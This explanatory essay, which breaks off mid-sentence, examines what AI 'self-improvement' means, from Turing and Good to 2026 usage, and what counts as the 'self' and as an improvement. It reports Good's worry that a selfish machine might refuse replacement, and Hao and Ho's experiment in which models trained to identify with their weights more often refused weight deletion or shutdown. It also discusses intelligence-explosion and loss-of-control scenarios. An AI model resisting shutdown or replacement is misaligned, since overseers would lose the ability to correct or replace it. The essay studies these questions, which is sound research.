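# What "self-improvement" means for an AI system, and how far the comparison with a self-operating surgeon holds

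## How AI systems are built, and where the idea of self-improvement comes from

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement means a gain in a system's abilities that comes from the system's own work. In 2016, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski compared this to a surgeon operating on their own brain. A surgeon cannot become a better surgeon that way, so it is not obvious why an AI system could do the equivalent. How well the comparison holds depends a good deal on what an AI system consists of and which part would be changed.

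### What a model consists of

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on a neural network, a very long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers. The input numbers represent pieces of text, and the output numbers give the probability of each piece of text that might come next. Many small units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the total, and passes the result to the units after it.

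The weights determine how the network behaves. A large network has billions of them, and nobody picked their values by hand. People do design the architecture, which is the number of units, how they are arranged in layers, and which units feed into which. Architecture and weights together define a model, meaning a trained neural network. Two models can share an architecture but behave differently because their weights differ.

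Training sets a network's weights. A simple example is a network with one weight, w, which predicts a number y by multiplying an input x by w. If w starts at 1 and the training data contain the pair x = 2, y = 6, the network predicts 2 instead of 6. Squaring the difference gives an error score (the "loss") of 16. The learning algorithm then calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as w changes. Here the slope is 2(wx − y)x = −16, so raising w slightly lowers the loss. A common rule subtracts a small multiple of the slope from the weight. With a multiple of 0.05, w rises from 1 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. After enough repetitions, w settles near 3 and the prediction is close to 6.

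Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions of weights at once. The training data are mostly text. The objective is the score that training is meant to improve. At first it measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text, and later stages use other objectives, such as ratings of whole answers. Training code feeds in the data, applies the learning algorithm and spreads the arithmetic over thousands of chips. The data, objectives, algorithm, code and hardware together make up the training process.

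### Training a model and running it

When training ends, the developers save the weights to a file. To run the model, software loads that file and does the calculation in one direction only, from the input text to a likely next piece of text. The software adds that piece to the text and repeats the calculation. Each pass reads the weights but doesn't change them.

A model's weights could change during use, and some researchers build systems in which they do, but companies normally keep them fixed for practical reasons. Training adjusts the weights to improve a score, and an ordinary conversation rarely provides a reliable one. Training also takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the computer has to keep extra numbers for each weight. One set of weights typically serves many people at once, so an adjustment prompted by one user would alter the answers everyone else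 gets. Changing the weights after safety testing would also give users a version of the model that the company hadn't tested.

A chatbot can still appear to learn within a conversation. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction stays in the text that the model processes on every later pass, so it affects later answers. If that text is deleted, the correction is lost. Developers make such effects last longer with a scaffold, the ordinary software around a model. The scaffold consists of the model's standing instructions, the tools it can call, a store of saved notes, and the loop that controls when the model runs again. A model and its scaffold together form an agent. An agent that saves notes about a company's filing system may do its job much better in its second month than in its first, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

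So a change to an AI system can take hold at quite different points.

| Part changed | Effect on a model already running |
|---|---|
| Weights | Behaviour changes as soon as someone loads the new numbers |
| Architecture | Usually none until developers train a new model, because the old weights no longer fit |
| Learning algorithm, training data or training code | None; the change reaches only later training |
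| Scaffold | The agent behaves differently at once, with the same weights |
| Hardware | Much the same answers, sooner or more cheaply; larger training runs become affordable |

An AI system that writes better training code therefore improves a later model but does not change itself. People disagree about whether this counts as "self-improvement", and the disagreement stems from how the idea began.

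### From the child machine to seed AI

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described machine self-improvement in answer to the objection that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine might help to write its own programs, or predict the effects of changing its own structure. By observing the results of its behaviour, it could "modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He thought this would be possible in the near future.

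Turing developed his more detailed scheme after estimating the labour that programming would take. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to play his imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell machine from human by typed questions. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working at that rate could finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method, and proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

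Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can find the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. He also described teaching by reward and punishment signals, which make the behaviour just before them more or less likely to recur. He had tried this on one machine, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

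This scheme is fairly close to present practice. The child machine corresponds to an untrained network with its learning algorithm, the education to the training data and objective, and the adult to the finished model. But the improver, meaning whoever or whatever proposes and carries out changes to the design, is a human being in this scheme, and the machine does not influence how the next machine will learn.

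Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for a two-month, ten-man study whose aims included finding out how to make machines "improve themselves". Historians usually count the study, planned for the summer of 1956, as the start of the field. In three sentences on the subject, McCarthy and his colleagues wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things best described as self-improvement, that some schemes for this already existed, and that the question could perhaps be studied in the abstract. The proposal does not define the "self" or what would count as better. It does hint at why anyone would want such a machine. McCarthy and his colleagues thought the main obstacle to simulating the brain's higher functions was that people could not write programs good enough for the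 computers they already had.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, gave the idea its best-known form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine that was good enough "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would follow. The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile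 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings sometimes drop this condition, but Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

The definition alone does not establish that an explosion would follow. The argument requires only that the machine be good at engineering another machine. It does not require the machine to inspect or alter its own workings.

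Good knew that there was an alternative. In an earlier essay, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of the baby Newton. People would educate this last one, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Its knowledge of its own construction would thus come from lessons, much as a medical student learns anatomy, and no inward look was necessary. Good then raised a difficulty. A selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one. His remedy was to let it "improve itself, for example, by becoming larger". He evidently regarded replacing oneself and improving oneself as different things, at least where the machine's motives were concerned. The boundary did not strike him as sharp, though: if several machines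 communicated closely enough, he wrote, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. (His guess for when all this would happen was 1978.)

Self-editing became central with "seed AI", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The term was in use by 7 September 1998, when Yudkowsky (1998), in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, told a mailing list about a half-finished, book-length document also titled "The Art of Seed AIs". Its table of contents lists sections on self-enhancement and "self-swallowing compilers". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, said he had invented the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the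 available hardware or becomes clever enough to develop nanotechnology. Yudkowsky added that such a system needs self-awareness, by which he meant an accurate model of itself, not conscious experience.

This definition requires much more than Good's, because a seed AI could not start improving itself without understanding how it works, while Good's machine could design a better machine without any such understanding. The definition also fits a program that people wrote line by line better than it fits a neural network. The code that defines a large model's architecture is short, and rewriting it does not change what the model has learned, because nearly all of that is stored in the weights.

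For a long time neither version produced much. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traced the idea back to Turing and Dartmouth and reported half a century of consistent failure to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely. By then, critics called the belief in such a system the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall was writing before today's large neural networks, so his verdict covers an older kind of program. Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the literature, supplied definitions, sorted self-improving software into types, and examined the limits that computation might place on the process.

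### What the phrase means in 2026

Some recent sources still describe self-improvement as an AI system changing its own source code. A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's article *Recursive self-improvement* describes a scenario in which early general-purpose AI systems rewrite their own code and so set off an intelligence explosion. A Der Spiegel article (2026) on "open-ended" algorithms, which look for ever harder problems and learn from each one, describes AI meant to experiment "with its own program code".

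Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the phrase differently. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop "its own successor" fully autonomously. This is roughly Good's machine, except that it would produce its successor through a training run instead of a blueprint. But the wording varies. Elsewhere in the piece, AI systems "design and refine themselves", and future versions of Claude are "continuously improved by Claude itself". Claude is the name of a series of models, so that last phrase can be true of the series even if no single model ever changes.

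One of Anthropic's tests gives a small example of self-improvement in the successor sense. With each release, the company gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The exercise makes the small model's training faster but leaves Claude's own weights unchanged.

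Accounts also differ on how much human help the definition allows. Anthropic wrote "fully autonomously," but Scientific American wrote "with little human input" when it reported on the piece. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term in a still weaker sense, to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and Anthropic said it was already seeing early signs of this. In the same article, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, a forecast about the strict sense. OpenAI had also used the term in a December 2025 post, calling recursive self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

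Whether AI self-improvement has already started depends on how it is defined. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company. That is probably enough to meet the loose definition, but it does not meet the strict one. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet", and that Claude still falls well short of people in judging which goals are worth pursuing.

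## What the "self" in self-improvement refers to

Most claims about AI self-improvement, such as Anthropic's claim that Claude improves Claude, assume a boundary around the system that both does the work and benefits from it. People draw that boundary in at least five places.

The smallest thing the "self" could refer to is one running copy of a model, a single process working through a single text. A popular chatbot runs many copies at once, and the set of weights they share is a second candidate. A third is the agent, which is the weights plus a scaffold. A fourth is a line of models, which is everything a developer releases in one series, such as Claude or GPT. The largest candidate is a whole laboratory, with its models, staff, code and chips.

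Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, described what would make each of several such selves persist over time and what would end it. A running copy ends when its process ends, even if someone saves the text and replays it. A set of weights is the same self on any machine, but changing the weights produces a different individual. A line of models survives any change to one member and ends only when no members are left. Hao and Ho also considered a more abstract self, the system's goal, which lasts as long as anything pursues it. Deleting a saved model would therefore end the self defined by its weights, remove one member from the line of models, and leave the goal unaffected if something else still pursued it.

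Copies that share weights are also less unified than one might expect. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) contrasts today's chatbots with Samantha, the AI in the 2013 film *Her*, who knows how many conversations she is having at once. Chatbots lack this integration, so if a user corrects one copy, the others go on making the mistake.

### Five test cases

A candidate counts as the self that improved only if it did the work and still exists to have the gain. The table applies these two tests to five cases.

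| Case | Running copy | Weights | Agent | Line of models | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rewrites its scaffold | Only if the change takes effect mid-run | No | Yes | Only if the developer adopts the change | Only if the agent works there |
| A model trains on its own graded output | No | Depends how much change a model can survive | Same doubt | Yes | Yes |
| Model A writes the code that trains model B from scratch | No | No | No | Yes, if B joins the series | Yes, if both are in-house |
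| Two firms' models improve each other | No | Only by way of the other firm | Only by way of the other firm | Only by way of the other firm | Only by way of the other firm |
| A system only gets more hardware | No, unless it obtained the hardware | Same | Same | Same | Yes, in the weak sense that it bought the chips |

Suppose an agent that processes invoices keeps misreading dates, so it writes a date-checking tool and adds it to its scaffold. The agent has improved itself, although its weights haven't changed. The copy that wrote the tool may not benefit, because many scaffolds have to restart before a change takes effect.

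Who makes the change also matters. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) sorts updates into "Self", where the agent produces the change, "Teacher", where a separate role produces it from the agent's records, and "Joint", where both contribute. These labels also depend on where the boundary of the "self" is drawn. If the teacher runs on the same weights as the agent, the change comes from outside the agent but from the same model.

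Training on graded output is harder to classify. A model might write a thousand answers to mathematics problems, which a checking program marks and a learning algorithm uses to adjust the weights so that correct answers become more likely. The model supplied the answers, but the checker graded them and the learning algorithm changed the weights. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* nevertheless gives a model that generates material for updating its own weights as an example of a Self update. Under Hao and Ho's criterion for weights, any change to the numbers produces a different individual, so no model could improve this way. Few people describe a small update like that, but anyone who says the model itself got better needs a looser criterion, and must then say how much the weights can change before it becomes a different model.

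When model A writes the code that trains model B from scratch, B starts with random weights rather than A's. The "self" that improved can then only be the model line or the laboratory. The model line is an odd choice, because whether B belongs to it may depend on what the developer names B, and the name doesn't change the engineering.

The case of two firms comes from an analogy in *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk. A recursive function is a piece of code that calls itself. The post describes a function f that only calls g, and a function g that only calls f. Neither calls itself, but they keep calling each other until the computer runs out of memory. Similarly, two AI systems that cannot modify themselves might each modify the other for their own purposes, and both would keep improving.

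Researchers have seen something like this on a small scale. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites work on learned optimizers, which are programs that have learned how to adjust a network's weights. The optimizers started from random settings, trained one another and then sped up their own training. In his debate with Yudkowsky, published as a book, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools improve one another. It is natural to call that company the self, but if the same loop ran between two competing firms, there would be no such natural unit.

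Adding hardware leaves the self unchanged, so the doubt is whether the system did the work and whether the gain counts as self-improvement. The system does nothing when a developer installs more chips, though an agent that rents more computers has at least done something. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, still would not count renting them as recursive self-improvement, because the system hasn't become better at improving itself. It would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, not buy more of the kind it has. This view seems right for a single program but less so for a laboratory, where more chips allow more experiments. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, by contrast, lists obtaining more hardware as a type of self-improvement.

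A commenter on the LessWrong post made fixed hardware part of the definition: agent X has "self-modified" into agent Y only if Y has the same hardware resources as X had. The aim was to separate changing oneself from emulation, which means working through another program's steps without becoming that program. A person with enough paper could emulate any program by hand, only extremely slowly. The commenter proposed measuring this with an emulation penalty:

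penalty = time the AI needs to emulate a program ÷ time the program takes when run directly

An AI that can write and run machine-level code has a penalty of 1, while the person with paper has a penalty in the billions. On this measure, a system with a low penalty for every program could become almost any program its hardware can run.

### "Easy" and "hard" self-improvement

In 2026 another LessWrong post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, proposed splitting the term in two. In "easy" recursive self-improvement, AI gets good enough at research to replace the people who develop AI, and then builds other, better AI. GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be an example. In "hard" recursive self-improvement, an AI changes itself in some way other than adjusting its weights, as if GPT-5 turned itself into something else without losing any of the information in its weights. The new version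 has exactly the same memories and goals but, for example, needs less computing power.

The post's example of the hard kind is a language model that replaces its ordinary layers with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn curves instead of single numbers, and somehow remains intact. The author calls this example completely unrealistic and suspects that neural networks may not be able to do this at all.

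One commenter could not see how creating "a new version of itself" differs from creating a successor. The author replied that the hard kind keeps all memories and goals, while in the easy kind model A trains model B from scratch. The two kinds do differ in how much carries over, but developers can carry over nearly any amount. For instance, they can train a new model from scratch on the old model's answers, so that it picks up much of the old behaviour without any of the old weights.

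Another commenter described a case in between and called it "medium". An AI adds new weights to its network, sets them to zero, and lets training move them away from zero. Take the one-weight network that predicts y as wx, after training has brought w to 3. Someone adds a second unit, which computes some other function h(x), and gives it a weight v of zero:

y = 3x + 0 × h(x)

The architecture has changed, but every prediction is the same as before. So one can change a neural network's architecture and keep everything it has learned, at least at the moment of the change. If a non-zero v would lower the loss, further training can find it. Any improvement comes from this later training, which can also alter the old weights.

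The split also fits common cases poorly. Training on graded output changes only the weights, so it isn't hard self-improvement, and it doesn't build a different AI, so it isn't clearly easy self-improvement either. An agent that makes its scaffold more efficient changes something other than its weights and keeps its memories and goals. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is hard self-improvement, yet agents can already do it.

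The author also says that the hard kind carries no danger of misalignment (an AI having goals other than those its developers intended), since there is no successor whose goals could differ. But this follows only because the definition stipulates that the goals stay the same. For an actual rewrite, that would have to be shown. A third commenter thought self-improvement was more of a continuum, gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writing most of the code used to improve it, and asked how little humans need to be involved before this fully counts as self-improvement.

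### Lermen's case for a narrow meaning

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen would reserve the term for something much rarer. He argues that Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, meant an AI that improves itself by rewriting the algorithm it is running on. Lermen's "true" version therefore requires an AI to modify itself directly and to be self-transparent, meaning that it understands how its own thinking works. His example is an AI that realizes its working memory is too small for good research and edits it.

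Lermen thinks present models cannot do this because they have no special insight into how they work. An automated researcher might identify its memory as inadequate without being able to work out how to enlarge it. It would mostly curate data, tune settings and improve training tasks, much as human researchers do. He sees OpenAI's stated goal of recursive self-improvement as a plan for this kind of automated research.

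Lermen cares about the word because he thinks the two processes have different consequences. He thinks true self-improvement would very probably lead to a "fast takeoff", a rapid climb to far higher intelligence, since the AI could make a change and quickly see its effect. An AI that understood how its own preferences were stored might also preserve them more easily. Automated research would have slower feedback, and each generation could drift further from the original goals. He still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and he thinks humans eventually lose control in both cases.

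This is mostly fair as a history of the term. But the idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to Good, whose machine only had to be skilled at designing another machine. The definition Lermen quotes from the LessWrong wiki's entry *Recursive self-improvement* requires only that a system improve its own ability to make self-improvements. A laboratory full of AI researchers could do that without any of them understanding themselves.

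A system can also meet one of Lermen's two requirements without meeting the other. A program could change its own weights at random and keep whatever scored better, without understanding why. Model A might understand model B completely and edit it precisely, which would be transparent but not self-modification. If A and B had the same weights, it is hard to say whether this would count as self-modification. The distinction is most useful as two separate questions, about how directly a system can change itself and how well it understands what it is changing.

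Other recent writers disagree about the word "self" in much the same way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement depends fundamentally on self-reference, and looks for the formal capacity a system would need to have. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says in a footnote that the "self" is purely structural, and that "recursive auto-improvement" would do equally well. It also uses the term self-reference there, but only to mean that the improvement process refers back to itself, which is a weaker condition. The two firms illustrate the difference, because the process loops back although neither firm's model needs any knowledge of itself.

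### When nothing of the original is left

Yampolskiy raised a different problem. A system that repeatedly improves itself will eventually replace most of its source code, so if the self was the code, it is unclear what remains to be called the self. He suggested avoiding this problem by reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement". On this reading, the system is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, rather than trying to improve itself.

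This is a reasonable solution for the programs Yampolskiy had in mind, but it works less well for neural networks, because someone could keep all of a model's code and retrain the weights until the model behaved quite differently. It also leaves the problem of telling whether the goals are still the same. Yampolskiy asked whether some parts of such a system, perhaps the encoded goals or the module that verifies changes, would have to stay fixed from one generation to the next, like stretches of DNA that many species share.

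Philosophers have met a similar difficulty with people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put one half into the body of each of his two brothers. Two people wake up, both with his memories and character. They cannot both be Parfit, because they are two people and he was one. Picking one of them would be arbitrary. It also seems wrong to say that he has died, since he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and it would be strange if a second success killed him. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is, as Hao and Ho put it in their appendix, psychological continuity and connectedness, whether or not these add up to identity.

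Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an event or still holding an old intention. Identity may be said to come in degrees because there can be more or fewer of these links, although "the same person" is strictly a yes-or-no label that people apply when there are enough of them.

A company can copy a neural network's file, then train one copy further on law and the other on chemistry, and both have an equal claim to be the original. The amount that carries over from one system to the next also varies smoothly. Changing the scaffold keeps all the weights, and a short round of training changes them a little. A new model trained on the old one's answers inherits some behaviour but no weights, and a model trained from scratch by code that the old one wrote may inherit little except the old model's design choices. No point on this scale separates a new version of the same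 system from a successor, so the LessWrong commenter was right to be puzzled.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* suggests why the puzzle feels stranger for people than for software. Nobody can copy a human self several times and change each copy differently, or combine parts of several selves into a new one. The ordinary concept of a self depends on a kind of unity that a computer file lacks.

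### Which questions depend on identity

How fast abilities grow does not depend on identity. Let Aₙ stand for the ability of the nth system, and suppose that each system produces the next with a gain g that depends on its own ability:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + g(Aₙ)

The growth rate depends on g and on how long each step takes. The equation is the same whether system n+1 is a modified version of system n or a new model trained from random weights. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) accordingly defines recursive self-improvement over a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts both an AI improving its own files and an AI building an entirely new system. Lermen's point about fast feedback still applies to how long each step takes. Rewriting a running program might take minutes, while training a large model takes weeks or months.

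Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computers, and doesn't require one AI that rewrites itself. They define it as a process in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. They also warn that AI doing a growing share of research work doesn't by itself show that such a process exists.

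Someone measuring growth in only one of the two firms would see its model improving with outside help and would miss the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole AI research and development system rather than of an isolated agent. Yampolskiy calls the joint progress of human-AI teams "indirect" recursive improvement, and says that one can't really speak of self-improvement while the human scientists stay unenhanced. His objection is to the word "self", and accepting it wouldn't change the growth rate.

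A system's motives depend on its identity, or at least on what it takes itself to be. Good worried that a selfish machine might refuse to replace itself with a better one, and whether a change counts as replacement depends on what the machine regards as itself. Hao and Ho tested a modest version of this idea. They took five models with public weights and trained separate versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, none of which contained preferences or intentions. In one test, an operator asked each version to approve replacing its weights with an equally good set and deleting the old ones. Based on the rates for each model in the paper's appendix, versions that had learned to identify with their weights refused 71% of the time on average, compared with 5% for versions that had learned to identify with their line of models.

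The untrained models already refused about 53% of the time, so identifying with the weights added about 18 percentage points. (The main text of the paper gives the increase as 45 points, which doesn't match the appendix.) In a second test, which gave a cleaner result, the operator proposed to shut the system down, delete its weights and hand its work to another system. Versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time when the replacement was an exact duplicate and 18% of the time when it was an unrelated model. Versions that identified with one running process approved 11% and 5% of the time, respectively. The shutdown was the same in every case, but an exact duplicate preserved the self only for versions that identified with their weights.

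Hao and Ho also found that versions whose self can exist in several places at once were more willing to have themselves copied for no practical benefit. Average approval rose from 15% to between 42% and 53%, although in Google's Gemma it fell from 69% to 12% or less. All these figures come from multiple-choice answers about imagined situations, with a single training run for each version. They are evidence about how models answer such questions, but they don't show what a model would do with real control over its weights. Developers have not settled on one definition of the self. According to Hao and Ho, OpenAI's published specification for its models defines the assistant only as the participant that the user talks to, while Anthropic's leaves open how Claude relates to its underlying network.

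Responsibility depends on identity too, but here people can decide the matter. Suppose an agent promises a customer a refund, and the shop's supplier retrains the model the next day. It isn't obvious whether the retrained agent is the same one, but the customer doesn't need to know as long as somebody owes the refund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that personhood is a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems, not a property to be discovered. A society could, for example, create an "individual" for an AI system so that others can make contracts with it. Companies already work this way, since a company keeps its debts even when all its staff have changed.

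The right boundary may depend on the purpose. A contract should probably remain valid after a software update, but a safety check should not automatically carry over. Yampolskiy points out that a proof of safety applies only to the source code it covers, so every rewrite needs a new proof. He suspects, though, that proving a slightly modified program safe would be easier than starting again.

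## What counts as an improvement

We can know which system changed and who changed it without knowing whether anything got better. "Improvement" can mean at least five outcomes, and a system can achieve one without the others.

An improvement can be a better answer within one session. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an October 2026 review of robot learning, mentions Rapid Motor Adaptation, a control method that infers current conditions from a robot's recent history and adjusts to them but keeps nothing for later. An improvement can also be a lasting gain on a task. If a robot arm keeps missing a grasp and then trains on a person's corrections, it should still grip better next week.

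A third possibility is the same quality with less computation. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model and a further-trained version of it on hard graph-colouring puzzles, in which linked points of a network must have different colours. With one attempt per puzzle, the starting model got 12% right and the trained version 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both solved every puzzle at least once. If the puzzles were all equally hard, the starting model would need about eight attempts per puzzle on average and the trained version about one.

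A system may also learn new tasks faster. MAML, a 2017 method, trains a network on many tasks to find starting weights that need only a few adjustments for a new task. Before those adjustments, the network may do badly at every task. Finally, a system may get better at making improvements. DERL, a 2025 system, trains a component to propose reward rules for training other models, based on how well those models then perform. If this works, the component gets better at improving other models.

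A higher score often doesn't show which of these happened. On the graph-colouring puzzles, an evaluator would report a dramatic new skill after allowing one attempt, but no change after allowing 2,048.

### Better learners, procedures and improvers

The robot review defines each claim by the comparison that would establish it. Let L be a learner, such as the grasping robot, and J(L) its score on a test kept apart from its training. A new version L′ is a better learner if

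J(L′) > J(L)

A learning procedure P decides what experience to collect, how to judge it, which data to use and how to update the learner. P(L) is the learner that comes out when P trains L on a fixed budget. A new procedure P′ is better than P if it gets further from the same starting learner, L₀:

J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀))

Adding a corrected grasp to the robot's training data can produce a better learner, while a new rule for choosing which failed grasps to correct can produce a better procedure. The review also describes an intermediate case, a "later-learning benefit", in which something saved from earlier work, such as MAML's starting weights, helps an unchanged procedure train a later learner.

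An improver, in the review's narrow sense, revises procedures. It takes a record of failures F and returns a procedure I(F). Write I₀ for an improver before it has learned anything from earlier repairs and I₁ for the same improver afterwards, and let J of a procedure be the score of the learner it trains from L₀. The improver has become better if, on failures it hasn't seen before,

J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

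The review requires one more step before it attributes a gain to recursion. I₁ must now revise itself, using what it has learned, to produce a successor S₁. For comparison, the experimenters revise the same I₁ with that knowledge withheld, which gives S₀. Recursion requires both

J(S₁(F)) > J(I₁(F)) and J(S₁(F)) > J(S₀(F))

Gains could begin to compound once the improved improver has helped to make its own next improvement. J measures success at tasks, so checking that the change has preserved a system's goals requires a separate test.

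Each comparison needs controls. Suppose a robot scores 70% under its old procedure, switches to a new one and then scores 80%. This doesn't show that the new procedure is better, because more practice under the old one might have raised the score as much. The review therefore calls for matched learners, which have the same starting point, resources and tests and differ only in the component under study.

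A frozen-knowledge control keeps the improver but withholds what it learned from earlier repairs. This is easy if the knowledge is in a file of notes, since the experimenters can restore an old copy. It is much harder if the knowledge is in the improver's weights, a case that needs its own experimental design, according to the review. S₁ must also beat its parent. Otherwise, if revising without the knowledge did harm, an improver that had only learned to leave itself unchanged would look like a success.

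A fixed-improver control keeps the original improver in place while everything else improves. Outperforming this control shows that revising the improver helped, but not which piece of knowledge was responsible. An unchanging improver can keep producing better procedures without any recursion, and so can a team of engineers who are becoming more skilled. According to the review, existing robot studies support claims of better learners, benefits to later learning and better procedures, but none has yet isolated a gain due to recursion.

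In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of change. Local improvement changes behaviour within one episode only. Persistent system adaptation carries a change into later interactions. Recursive development changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future updates. They mention a coding agent that rewrote the software coordinating its own work and scored higher on a benchmark. They say that whether this was recursive development depends on whether the rewrite affected how later updates came about.

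Gong and colleagues define "recursive" more loosely than the robot review does. Eureka, a system that rewrites the reward rules for training simulated robots, seems to qualify under their definition because it changes part of a learning procedure. The robot review counts it as procedure improvement instead, because the search that rewrites the rules stays the same. Gong and colleagues also classify changes without assuming that they help, so an agent that rewrote its own grading rules and made them worse would still undergo recursive development. That suits a paper about safety, where harmful changes matter at least as much as useful ones, but it means their three categories can't replace the robot review's tests.

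### Why "more intelligent" needs a measure

All of these inequalities depend on J. In a robotics experiment, J can be the share of successful grasps, but "more intelligent" doesn't specify a task, so anyone who claims that a system has become more intelligent has to say which tasks count and how much weight each one gets.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), proposed counting every environment that a computer program could produce. An agent π has intelligence

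Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in each one, scaled between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count most. The result is a weighted average of performance, apart from a constant factor. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. Program lengths also depend on the choice of programming language.

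François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a developer can make a system skilled at any given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A skill counts for more on his measure when the task is less familiar to the system, and for less when the system needed more built-in knowledge and experience to acquire it.

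A toy example shows how the two differ. Three systems each play 100 rounds of ten equally weighted games. In each game, a system scores 0 per round until it has learned the game and 1 per round afterward.

| System | Solutions supplied in advance | Rounds needed to learn any other game | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 40 | 0.6 |
| B | Five games | 40 | 0.8 |
| C | None | 20 | 0.8 |

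Changing A into B raises average performance but not learning efficiency, because B still needs 40 rounds of practice for any game whose solution it wasn't given. Changing B into C leaves the average at 0.8 but halves the practice needed for an unfamiliar game, so it is an improvement by Chollet's measure but not by Legg and Hutter's.

Someone who only wants those five games played well should prefer B. An AI system that does research needs some of both, since much of research is knowing what other people have already found. But if it is meant to reach results that nobody could have loaded into it, learning efficiency matters more.

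### New ability or ability brought out

The evidence on whether models can train themselves to be more capable is ambiguous in a similar way. Most of it concerns training on graded output, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Related methods have produced new strategies in games such as Go, but researchers disagree about whether training on graded output gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing abilities more reliably.

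In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training adds ability by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1%, the model will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training adds ability, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original model when both get many attempts.

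In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those same problems.

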